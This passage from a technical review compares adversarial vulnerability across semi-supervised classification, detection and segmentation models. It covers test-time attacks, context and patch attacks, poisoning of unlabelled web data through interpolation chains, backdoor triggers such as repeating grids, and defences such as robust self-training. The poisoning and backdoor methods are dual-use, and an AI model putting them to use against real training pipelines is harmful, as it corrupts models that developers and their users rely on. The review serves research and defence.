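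In Mao and colleagues' own results, one-step FGSM at 4/255 reduced the mIoU of their segmentation-only network from 48.58 to 26.35. PGD reduced it further, to 13.04 in ten steps and 10.15 in 100. Averaging may have given this network some protection, but its mIoU still fell by 79% in relative terms after 100 steps.

Evidence from very small budgets gives the theory little support, although segmentation models should have their clearest advantage there because the gradient has little room to change. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) found that a budget of 0.25/255 cut the IoU of every model tested by at least 9%. At about the same budget, plain PGD removed similar shares of accuracy from the supervised PSPNet and the ImageNet classifiers compared in the previous section. Even such a rough comparison should have revealed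 a protection factor of 0.03.

Mao and colleagues, citing Arnab and colleagues among others, say their theorem explains why segmentation is inherently more robust than classification. Later attacks have cast doubt on whether segmentation has this advantage. Averaging still makes a joint attack harder to optimise in some conditions, and it may help explain why FGSM did relatively little harm to semi-supervised segmentation models in Jo, Kim and Suh's experiments.

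### Context

An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. A pixel in the middle of a grey area could belong to a road, a wall or a lorry, so a segmentation model uses the surroundings to help classify it. This means an attacker can change the pixel's label by altering the surroundings as well as the pixel itself.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tested this directly on 512 by 1,024 pixel Cityscapes images in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. Their attack changed only static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles as the nearest background class. They then banned changes within a given distance of any moving object. The table shows the percentage of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label under a per-pixel limit on the changes. The attack stopped once this reached 90%.

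| Network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN, an early segmentation network, makes the least use of distant surroundings. PSPNet pools features over regions of several sizes, and PSANet connects every position in the feature map to every other. All the networks except DRN have the same ResNet backbone, so the differences between them come mainly from what the designers added to it. Smaller perturbations do not explain FCN's advantage. In a related test in which the attacker could change all the static areas, the perturbation reached 0.07 of the pixel range for FCN and only 0.02 for PSANet.

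Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to distant changes. Their results point more specifically to context, since DANet's clean mIoU was only 0.67, against 0.66 for FCN, and the attack still worked far better on it. (They also report a test on Pascal VOC, but its figures for FCN and PSANet are identical to those for Cityscapes, probably because of a copying error.)

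A single patch can also exploit context in many images. Nakka and Salzmann trained one patch for each network and placed it in the centre of unseen street scenes. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the pixel labels predicted by PSANet, 11% of those predicted by PSPNet and 4% of those predicted by FCN.

Detectors have the same weakness. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put a patch in the top-left corner of Pascal VOC images and trained it to make YOLOv2 miss one class of object. They used only images in which no object of that class touched the patch, and ignored false detections on the patch itself, so the fall in mAP had to come from objects elsewhere. Plain white patches and random noise had no effect. The table shows the effect of changing how much context the detector could use.

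| Detector | Clean mAP | With patch | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 27% |
| Later filters cut to 1×1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0% |
| Trained on objects pasted into other images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 8% |
| Penalty on influence from outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 15% |

Cutting the later filters to 1×1, which stops them from combining neighbouring positions, made the attack fail completely but lowered the detector's clean mAP by 17 points. The penalty kept almost all the clean performance and removed nearly half of the attack's damage. Saha and colleagues point out that developers could also apply it to unlabelled images, because it acts on the detector's own boxes and needs no true labels.

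The effect of context also depends on the type of detector. In Chen and colleagues' driving experiments, a similar corner patch did far more damage to FCOS and SSD than to Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN crops the features around each proposed region before classifying that region, which may limit the influence of a distant patch.

The effect of receptive field size is less clear when attacks cover the whole image. Arnab and colleagues compared eight segmentation architectures. On Cityscapes, Dilated-Net was slightly more robust without the added module that widens its receptive field, although the module improves its score on clean images. But a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three resolutions was more robust than any other network, including the more accurate PSPNet. Under FGSM at 8/255, it kept 53% of its IoU, compared with 38% for the version that uses only full resolution.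 Much of this advantage disappeared under an iterative attack, where the figures were 22% and 16%. Perturbations made at one resolution often had little effect at another, which explains DeepLab's result better than the size of its receptive field does.

Context can also make attacks less effective. According to *SegTrans*, a segmentation model can use links between objects, such as a motorcycle and its rider, to correct its prediction for one of them after an attack, which weakens attacks transferred from a surrogate model. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes a similar smoothing effect from neighbouring pixels and finds that pixels near object boundaries are easier to change. These observations are compatible with the distant attacks on PSPNet and PSANet, because an attacker who has the network's gradients can find and change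 the surroundings that matter, while an attacker without them may change an object but leave intact the context that identifies it.

Context is limited as an explanation for why vulnerability differs between tasks, because a classifier's output also depends on the whole image. A wide receptive field lets distant perturbations affect the prediction for a pixel or box, but it does not make that prediction more exposed than a classifier's. Context seems better at explaining why two segmentation models or two detectors differ in vulnerability.

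Semi-supervised training might change how much a model relies on context. CutMix, for example, trains the student to label a pasted rectangle correctly in its new surroundings. Saha and colleagues trained on pasted objects in a similar way, which reduced the damage from the patch to 8%. Repeating Nakka and Salzmann's distance test on one network trained with and without CutMix would show whether segmentation benefits too.

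### Sparse regions between classes

Consistency training makes a model's output change less around each unlabelled image. If the alterations are random noise z of size s, the average squared change in the output f is approximately

mean of ‖f(x + s·z) − f(x)‖² ≈ s² · ‖J‖²

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Lowering this loss flattens the function near the training images, so the steep part, where the prediction switches from one class to another, moves to places with few images. That is helpful if the true boundary also runs through a sparse region, a condition known as the cluster assumption. The boundary can then settle in the gap between, say, cats and dogs, at some distance from the examples on both sides.

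French, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations*, showed that the assumption fails for pixels. They treated segmentation as classifying the centre pixel of a patch and measured how much the patch changes when its centre moves by one pixel. With patches of 225 by 225 pixels, a realistic receptive field, the size of the change depended little on whether the centre crossed a class boundary, because almost all of the patch stays the same even when its centre moves from the road to the kerb.

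On Cityscapes, neighbouring patches on either side of a class boundary were about a third as far apart as a patch and the nearest one of the same class in another image. If the neighbouring patches are a distance d apart, a decision boundary midway between them is only d/2 from each. The model has to place the boundary that precisely and still generalise to patches about 3d away.

In a toy experiment with points on a plane, consistency training with random nudges put the boundary in the gap between the two classes when there was one. When the points filled the plane evenly, the same training flattened the learned function across the true boundary and did more harm than good. Nudging each point only parallel to the true boundary solved the problem. French and colleagues conclude that segmentation needs strong, varied alterations, such as CutMix, that rarely change a pixel's true class.

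Consistency training could therefore give a classifier a wider margin around its examples while making a segmentation model less decisive at the edges of objects. A model trained only on labels would not show this effect. French and colleagues did not study bounding boxes, but detection may fall in between. Many detectors learn to treat a candidate box as an object if its IoU with a ground-truth box is at least 0.5, so boxes with IoUs of 0.49 and 0.51 receive opposite labels despite containing almost the same pixels.

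### Virtual adversarial training as a test

Virtual adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the small perturbation that changes the model's own prediction most:

r* = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises D(f(x), f(x + r))

loss = D(f(x), f(x + r*))

Here D measures the difference between two predictions. The method needs no label because it compares the model's output only with its output on the original image. It pushes each example towards the nearest decision boundary and then trains the model not to change its prediction. If flattening across class boundaries were the main problem in segmentation, this method should perform particularly badly.

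French and colleagues compared it with other alterations on Pascal VOC, using DeepLab v2 and a moving-average teacher. The table shows mIoU on clean images for different shares of the 10,582 labelled training images.

| Training | 1/100 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 33.09 | 43.15 | 52.05 | 60.56 | 72.59 |
| Standard alterations | 32.40 | 42.81 | 53.37 | 60.66 | 72.24 |
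| Virtual adversarial training | 38.81 | 48.55 | 58.50 | 62.93 | 72.18 |
| CutMix | 53.79 | 64.81 | 66.48 | 67.60 | 72.54 |

With 1% of the labels, virtual adversarial training added 5.7 points, compared with 20.7 for CutMix. It did not cause the harm seen in the toy experiment, and it did better than standard alterations such as cropping. One possible reason is that a small adversarial perturbation crosses the model's decision boundary without crossing the true one. It can make the model label a road pixel as pavement, but it does not turn the patch around that pixel into the patch centred on the neighbouring pavement.

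The gain is also less certain than it appears in the table. French and colleagues could not match the labels-only results of earlier work with their own labels-only model. With 1/50 of the labels, their virtual adversarial training reached 48.55 mIoU, but an earlier study had reached 48.3 with the same type of network and no unlabelled images. On photographs of skin lesions, the method raised the IoU for lesions from 67.64 to 69.09, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the labels-only model.

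French and colleagues did not attack their models, so these scores cannot show whether failure of the cluster assumption makes segmentation more vulnerable. The assumption is not enough to make a classifier robust, since FixMatch's accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack. Distances between natural patches are also a poor guide to how much an attacker has to change an image, because an adversarial perturbation need not resemble a shift to the neighbouring pixel.

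If consistency training blurs the boundaries between classes, an attack should do the most additional damage close to those boundaries. The fragile edges described in *Erosion Attack* fit this prediction, but edges could be fragile in supervised models too. A direct test would train the same segmentation network three ways (with labels only, with virtual adversarial training and with CutMix), attack each version, and compare pixel accuracy at different distances from the nearest class boundary.

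## Attacks that alter the unlabelled training images

Semi-supervised learning can be attacked during training as well as at test time, because developers often collect unlabelled images in bulk from the web without inspecting them. If an attacker uploads poisoned images and the developer downloads them, the model pseudo-labels them and trains on the result. The attacker cannot attach labels, so the attack must make the model either assign a wrong pseudo-label or learn a false association from an image it pseudo-labels correctly. Checking every image by hand would cancel the saving that makes unlabelled images attractive, as Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*.

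### How a wrong pseudo-label spreads

Carlini's attack targets a single image. Suppose the attacker wants the trained model to classify one particular photograph of a dog as a bird. Adding the photograph to the unlabelled set achieves nothing, because the model will probably pseudo-label it "dog". Carlini instead added a chain of images that fade from a labelled bird into the dog:

x(α) = (1 − α) · x′ + α · x*

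Here x′ is the bird, x* is the dog, and α rises from 0 to 1 along the chain. Training then carries the label from one end to the other:

1. The model learns the bird from its human label.
2. The first images in the chain look almost the same as the bird, so the model soon classifies them as "bird" with high confidence, and this becomes their pseudo-label.
3. Training on these images raises the model's confidence that the next ones are birds too.
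4. The process repeats until the dog itself has the pseudo-label "bird".

Ordinary unlabelled images get their pseudo-labels in much the same way, from similar images that the model already classifies confidently. In one FixMatch run that Carlini traced, the model learned the labelled end of the chain within about ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the wrong label reached the target image at epoch 80.

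The table shows how many of eight attacks succeeded when Carlini poisoned 0.1% and 0.5% of the unlabelled images. UDA is closely related to FixMatch.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 → 8 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| UDA | 5 → 8 | 5 → 6 | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 → 8 | 7 → 8 | 6 → 8 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which is about 50 images on CIFAR-10, 67% of the attacks succeeded. At 0.5%, 91% did. The poisoned models kept their normal accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack. For comparison, Carlini cites a supervised attack that leaves all labels correct and needs to poison 1% of the training set to change the prediction for one CIFAR-10 image.

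With only eight attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. Carlini also trained 1,600 FixMatch models with half the unlabelled images and a quarter of the usual training, and 51% of the attacks on them succeeded. The success rate varied with the label the attacker wanted, from 25% for "horse" to 85% for labels such as "bird".

The attacker also has to know one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, half of the attacks succeeded at a poisoning rate of 1%. The others still made the model misclassify the target, but not as the class the attacker had chosen.

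### Are more accurate methods more vulnerable?

Carlini poisoned 0.2% of the unlabelled images in CIFAR-10 and compared seven semi-supervised methods trained with 250 labels. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely worked against four older methods, whose accuracy was at best about 60%. One of the four, Pseudo-Label, was by far the most vulnerable classifier in Jo, Kim and Suh's test-time attacks.

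To test whether higher accuracy made the methods more vulnerable, Carlini trained the three newer ones with a smaller model and fewer steps, which lowered their accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The attack then succeeded less often. He suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled images, including poisoned ones. The shorter training could also have ended before the wrong label had spread along the whole chain, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of accuracy.

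Extra labels, which also improve accuracy, often made models less vulnerable to poisoning. When the number of CIFAR-10 labels rose from 40 to 4,000, the number of successful attacks out of eight at a 0.1% poisoning rate fell from five to one for MixMatch and from five to two for UDA, but stayed at seven for FixMatch. Wang, Tu and colleagues had found the opposite under FGSM, where models trained on fewer labels kept more of their accuracy. If both results hold, using fewer labels may make a model somewhat more resistant to weak test-time attacks but somewhat less resistant to poisoning.

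### Finding the chain during training

Carlini's main defence looks for images whose predictions change together. The program records the model's prediction for every unlabelled image after each epoch. If image a influences image b, a change in the prediction for a should be followed one epoch later by a similar change for b. For K epochs, the mismatch between them is roughly

d(a, b) = Σ ‖Δₖ(a) − Δₖ₊₁(b)‖², summed over the epochs k

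where Δₖ is the change in the prediction after epoch k. The defence averages d over the five images that each image follows most closely. Ordinary images respond to many neighbours at once, so their average mismatch was about 0.02 in a typical FixMatch run. The poisoned images mainly followed one another, and all of them scored below 0.0002.

This separated poisoned from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence still found every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other photographs, so a developer would lose little by removing them. The main drawback is having to train the model twice, once to find the poisoned images and again without them.

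A simpler defence, which groups images by their pixel values and removes the largest group, also detected the faded chain. But small shifts or colour changes could prevent it from detecting the chain, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the training-based defence too.

### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor attack makes the trained model assign any image that carries a certain pattern, the trigger, to the attacker's target class. The model behaves normally on other images. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

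*DeHiB* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented an early backdoor attack through unlabelled data. The attack added an adversarial perturbation and a trigger to unlabelled images. The perturbation was meant to make the model pseudo-label the images as the target class, so that training would link the trigger to that class.

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, tested DeHiB on five semi-supervised methods by poisoning 100 images (0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set). The attack's success rate was 11% to 36% when the attacker had the developer's labelled images, and about 1% when the attacker had the same number of different labelled images.

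They attribute the failure to the random alterations used in semi-supervised training. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so shifting the image or changing its colours disrupts the perturbation. The model then recognises the original object and assigns the correct pseudo-label. Because the trigger appears on images with many different labels, the model learns to ignore it. But the alterations were the same in both versions of the test, so they cannot fully explain the failure. The attacker also needed a surrogate that closely matched the developer's model.

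Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, found the same problem with DeNeB, a related attack. DeHiB and DeNeB assume that the developer first trains the model on labelled images and only then adds the unlabelled ones. Against three methods that train on both kinds of image from the start, DeNeB succeeded 8% to 9% of the time, no better than random guessing among ten classes. When Feng and Li poisoned only images that belonged to the target class, its success rate rose to between 19% and 30%.

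Shejwalkar and colleagues designed their own attack to rely on correct pseudo-labels. If the target class is "horse", they add a faint repeating grid to photographs of horses. The model pseudo-labels these images as horses. The grid is the same in every image, so it is easier to learn than the varied appearance of real horses. It also covers the whole image, so part of it remains when the image is cropped or partly blanked out. The table shows success rates in percent with 0.2% of the training images poisoned (0.1% for UDA on CIFAR-10).

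| Dataset | FixMatch | All methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 81.5–96.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.8 | 91.8–97.1 |
| SVHN | 97.1 | 50.1–97.1 |
| STL10 | 92.4 | 49.8–92.4 |

Accuracy on clean images hardly fell. The attack tended to work less well when the model recognised the target class poorly, because fewer poisoned images then received the intended pseudo-label. This fits Carlini's finding about accuracy. In a few cases, however, the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time even though the model recognised the class well.

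A regular pattern can also be easier to remove. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) describes a defence that slightly changes the spatial frequencies of every unlabelled image before training. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.78% to 0%. The defence was designed for repeating triggers, so it may not work as well against others.

### Test-time and training-time attacks

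Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried three triggers in supervised training, where the poisoned images already have the target label. Narcissus, a backdoor attack designed for supervised models, uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 as percentages.

| Trigger | Supervised | Supervised, strong alterations | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares | 83.4 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
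| Narcissus | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Repeating grid | 99.8 | 88.9 | 88.1 |

The poisoning rate was 5% for the small squares in supervised training and 0.2% in every other case. Strong alterations often cover the squares or crop them out. Narcissus still worked under the same alterations in supervised training but failed completely in FixMatch, so the missing human label seems to affect whether the attack works.

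Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that Narcissus images fail to get the right pseudo-label. This is a little puzzling, because the images are photographs of the target class and should be as recognisable as those with the grid. The Narcissus perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 32/255, about the same as the strongest CIFAR-10 grid, at 30/255.

At test time, by contrast, much smaller adversarial perturbations are enough, as FixMatch's failure under PGD showed. The attacker computes such a perturbation for a finished model and needs it to work only once, whereas a perturbation in the training data has to keep working while the weights change and random augmentation alters the image at every pass. Conversely, the grid had no effect on models trained on clean data but became an effective trigger after poisoning. A model's accuracy under PGD is therefore a poor guide to how easily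 an attacker could poison it.

Small perturbations can still serve as triggers if the attacker designs them for their effect on training. Feng and Li used a surrogate model to create nearly invisible patterns for images of the target class, so that the poisoned images would change the weights much as ordinary images of that class would. This attack worked better than earlier ones on most of the methods they tested.

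### When the model labels boxes or pixels

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a poisoning or backdoor attack on a semi-supervised detector or segmentation model, so the three tasks cannot yet be compared on their vulnerability to these attacks. Attacks on supervised models show what a backdoor can do in each task, and how semi-supervised methods handle pseudo-labels suggests how the tasks might differ.

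FixMatch leaves an image out of the unlabelled loss when its prediction has low confidence, but in detection only the low-confidence box is discarded, and the student may then learn that the object is background. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) shows the harm that missing boxes can do in supervised training. The attack adds a trigger to a few objects in the training set and deletes their boxes, which teaches the detector to miss any object with the trigger. An attacker who poisons unlabelled images has no boxes to delete, but might get the same result by making the teacher less confident about certain objects. Soft Teacher's lower weight for doubtful background examples might limit this kind of poisoning.

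The effect of a misplaced box depends on the detector. Liu and colleagues' detector learns positions only from labelled images, so poisoned pseudo-boxes could not directly teach it wrong positions. Transformer detectors that match each pseudo-box to a single candidate could be more vulnerable. *Semi DETR* (2023) explains that an inaccurate pseudo-box can make such a detector treat one poor candidate as the object and the better ones as background.

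Segmentation methods usually exclude pixels below a confidence threshold from the loss, much as classification methods exclude low-confidence images. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation Using Unreliable Pseudo-Labels* that this can leave most pixels unused. Stronger backbones have the opposite problem of excluding too few pixels. Tarubinga's DINOv2 teacher was confident about almost every pixel in Pascal VOC, so a threshold would filter out few wrong labels if poisoning made the teacher confidently wrong.

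Having many labels in one image also complicates the attacks that worked in classification. A grid across a photograph of a horse always appears with the label "horse", but across a street scene it would appear with road, cars, people and sky, so the model would probably not learn to link it to any one of them. Carlini's chain works by filling the gap between two classes with new images. French and colleagues found no such gap between the classes of neighbouring pixels, so it is unclear whether a chain would have the same effect in segmentation.

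Supervised segmentation models can learn backdoors. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* describes a trigger that makes a model mislabel every pixel of one class, even though the trigger lies on other parts of the image. According to *ConSeg* (2025), simply relabelling cars as road in the training masks produces a weaker backdoor, because the new labels contradict the context in which the model has learned to expect cars and roads. A model that generates its own masks might resist such relabelling even more, but nobody has tested this.

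Any future comparison would need a way to count both poisoned data and successful attacks. Poisoning 0.2% of the images could affect a much larger or smaller share of the objects, depending on how crowded those images are. Backdoors in detectors can also change an object's class, hide the object or add a false object, as *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. Many defences built for classifiers assume one label per image and do not work for detectors.

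The closest evidence for detection comes from self-supervised pretraining. *SSL-OTA* (2024) reports two backdoor attacks on detectors that use self-supervised backbones, both with high success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small number of poisoned pretraining images put a backdoor into the backbone, and the backdoor carried over to later tasks. A semi-supervised detector or segmentation model could therefore inherit a backdoor from a public backbone even if all the developer's own images were clean.

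## Adversarial training with unlabelled images

Unlabelled images give an attacker a way to interfere with training, but they can also make a classifier more robust. Adding them to adversarial training has raised classification accuracy under attack by as much as 22 percentage points. This suggests that learning from unlabelled images is not in itself what makes semi-supervised models vulnerable.

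### Why robustness needs more data than accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers overfit badly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier trained with PGD withstood almost all attacks on its training images but fewer than 60% on new ones. More training images should narrow the gap, but labelling them is expensive.

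Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied how many of the images need labels in a toy problem from earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each "image" is a list of d numbers:

x = y · μ + σ · z

Here μ is the average image of the first class, z is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The classifier's weights θ are the average of y · x over the labelled examples, and it predicts the sign of θ · x. Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖² = d and σ² = √(d · n₀), so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable accuracy on clean images. When ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough, these numbers of examples are sufficient:

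| Goal | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error of at most 1/3 | n₀ | 0 |
| Error under attack of at most 0.1%, labels only | 4 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) | 0 |
| The same, with pseudo-labels | n₀ | 288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) |

An invented example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose d is 10 million, n₀ is 10, ε is 0.4 and every entry of μ is 1, which makes σ equal to 100. With ten labelled examples, each weight equals the correct value, 1, plus noise of about ±32. On a clean image, the effects of the noisy weights mostly cancel, and the classifier is right 84% of the time. An attacker prevents this cancellation by moving every number against the sign of its weight. As in the four-pixel example of FGSM, the score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This drop is about ten times the average clean score, so the attack almost always works.

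Training on more examples averages out the noise in the classifier's weights. This classifier needs about 1,100 labelled examples to withstand half of the attacks, and 6,400 are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1%, according to the formula in the table.

Pseudo-labels can take the place of true labels. The classifier trained on ten labels assigns pseudo-labels to a large unlabelled set with 84% accuracy. Averaging y · x with these pseudo-labels shrinks the correct part of each weight from 1 to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, because each wrong label subtracts μ instead of adding it. The direction of the weights hardly changes, and only the direction affects the prediction. About 2,400 unlabelled examples therefore achieve what 1,100 labelled ones would. The guarantee in the table is far more conservative and requires 460,800.

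Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack if it has too few labelled examples. With the values above, their proof applies only to training sets of about 12 examples or fewer, so the proven gap between accuracy and robustness becomes large only when d is enormous. Real photographs also follow a much more complicated distribution than two Gaussians.

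Irrelevant images make the unlabelled set less useful. Carmon and colleagues show that if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the two classes, the classifier needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result with a single label. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled points spread out most, then uses the one labelled point to decide which end belongs to which class. They also give a reason that does not depend on the toy problem. A classifier can be wrong under attack only if it is already wrong on the clean image or if the attack changes its prediction, so

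P(wrong under attack) ≤ P(wrong on the clean image) + P(an allowed change alters the prediction)

Estimating the first probability on the right takes labels. The second compares the model only with itself, so unlabelled images will do.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned this idea into a training method for neural networks:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images in the ordinary way.
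2. Use it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets with a loss that rewards stable predictions.

Ye and colleagues write the loss for the last step as

loss = (1/N) · Σ [ H(ŷᵢ, p(xᵢ)) + λ · KL(p(xᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ′)) ]

summed over all N labelled and unlabelled images. The first term is the cross-entropy between the prediction on the clean image xᵢ and its label ŷᵢ, which is a human label or a pseudo-label. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction on the attacked image xᵢ′ has moved from the prediction on the clean one:

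KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · log(p(c)/q(c)), summed over the classes c

Suppose a model with two classes predicts (0.90, 0.10) on a clean image. If an attack changes this to (0.85, 0.15), the divergence is 0.01, but if it changes it to (0.40, 0.60), the divergence is 0.55. A model that made the same prediction for every image would have no divergence, but its cross-entropy would be high. The factor λ sets the balance between accuracy and stability.

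The second term resembles consistency training, except that PGD searches for the most harmful change, while FixMatch picks a random one. Virtual adversarial training also searches for a harmful change, but Carmon and colleagues found that both it and heavy random alterations worked less well than their method.

They tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection. The last column gives accuracy under their strongest gradient attack at ε = 8/255. TRADES is a supervised method that uses the same kind of loss.

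| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 0 | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The first and last rows use the same unlabelled images, but changing the loss raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 62.5%. Models trained on pseudo-labelled images can therefore be robust, and ordinary self-training fails to make them so because of its loss.

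Adversarial training works almost as well when the extra images are unlabelled as when they are labelled. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images and added them to the 73,000 labelled ones, which raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025), which transfers robustness from labelled images to unlabelled images of a different kind, similarly reports that robustness barely changed when true labels replaced the method's usual pseudo-labels for generating the attacked training images.

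The extra images slow training because PGD attacks each of them repeatedly. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) proposes using clusters in the model's features to select a smaller set of images.

More data helps much less without a loss that rewards stability. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares existing models and finds that a tenfold increase in training data is associated with an attack success rate only about 4.4 percentage points lower. The average success rate was 34.3% for supervised models and 28.4% for self-supervised ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the type of training seems to matter little.

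### Robust classifiers with few labels

Carmon and colleagues had a label for every original CIFAR-10 image, which is unusual in semi-supervised learning. Ye and colleagues used 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, 1,000 on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, and generated their pseudo-labels with FixMatch. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
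|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 82.65 → 50.68 | 91.07 → 49.12 | 50.60 → 26.18 |
| SSAT-MBI | 83.31 → 51.21 | 91.40 → 49.83 | 50.65 → 26.39 |
| SSAT-MBI-AWR | 84.61 → 52.00 | 93.68 → 53.21 | 53.99 → 25.79 |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the undefended FixMatch models to 0% on all three datasets. The defence lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 to 12 points from FixMatch's 95.08%. It lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points on SVHN and by 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-100.

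Ye and colleagues' own method, SSAT-MBI, runs PGD on a training image and then moves the result back towards the clean image until the wrong class leads by only a set margin. Images near a decision boundary therefore receive smaller perturbations than those further away. The perturbation budget also grows during training, rising briefly above 8/255 before returning to it. The AWR variant gives more weight to the stability term on images that the model classifies well when clean but poorly when attacked.

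These refinements add 1.3 points to robust self-training on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the AWR variant is slightly worse than plain robust self-training under AutoAttack. Most of the protection therefore comes from the basic method.

Ye and colleagues did not adversarially train a model on the labelled images alone, so their results cannot show how much the unlabelled images contributed. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) introduces a new method, WSCAT, and compares it with this control and with an undefended supervised model. All the models in the table use the same architecture and 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and the attacks use ε = 8/255.

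| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | no | 78.85 | 4.37 | 0.00 |
| Mean Teacher | yes | 87.97 | 43.56 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | no | 58.95 | 30.15 | 25.44 |
| Robust self-training | yes | 73.22 | 49.39 | 42.94 |
| WSCAT, labels only | no | 62.82 | 36.12 | 30.00 |
| WSCAT | yes | 80.93 | 59.62 | 52.23 |

The first two rows include a supervised classifier for comparison, which the attacks on FixMatch lacked. Both the supervised and semi-supervised classifiers score zero, so ordinary training produces the weakness at this budget with or without unlabelled images. The two could still differ at smaller budgets. Under FGSM, Mean Teacher appears ten times as robust as the supervised model, but it kept only 1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so the FGSM result is probably weak evidence of real robustness.

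In the other four rows, the unlabelled images improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A model adversarially trained on 4,000 images alone misclassifies about 40% of clean photographs. For WSCAT, the unlabelled images raise clean accuracy by 18 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 22.

WSCAT differs from robust self-training in how it chooses the attacked images. Zhang and colleagues argue that PGD often changes only some of the fragile features that a model relies on. If a model recognises handwritten digits partly by colour and size, for example, an attack that changes only the colour leaves the model free to go on using size. Their attack therefore maximises

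KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + β · C(x′)

where C(x′) is large when the features of the attacked image are unlike those of other images that the model currently places in the same class. These groups come from the model's own predictions, so unlabelled images can join them.

WSCAT's 52.23% is marginally above Ye and colleagues' 52.00%, but WSCAT used a wider network and weaker pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 21.87% under AutoAttack with 10,000 labels, while Ye and colleagues reached 26.39% with 4,000. On images from 100 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, WSCAT's robust accuracy was just 7.27%. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a higher AutoAttack score for CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels.

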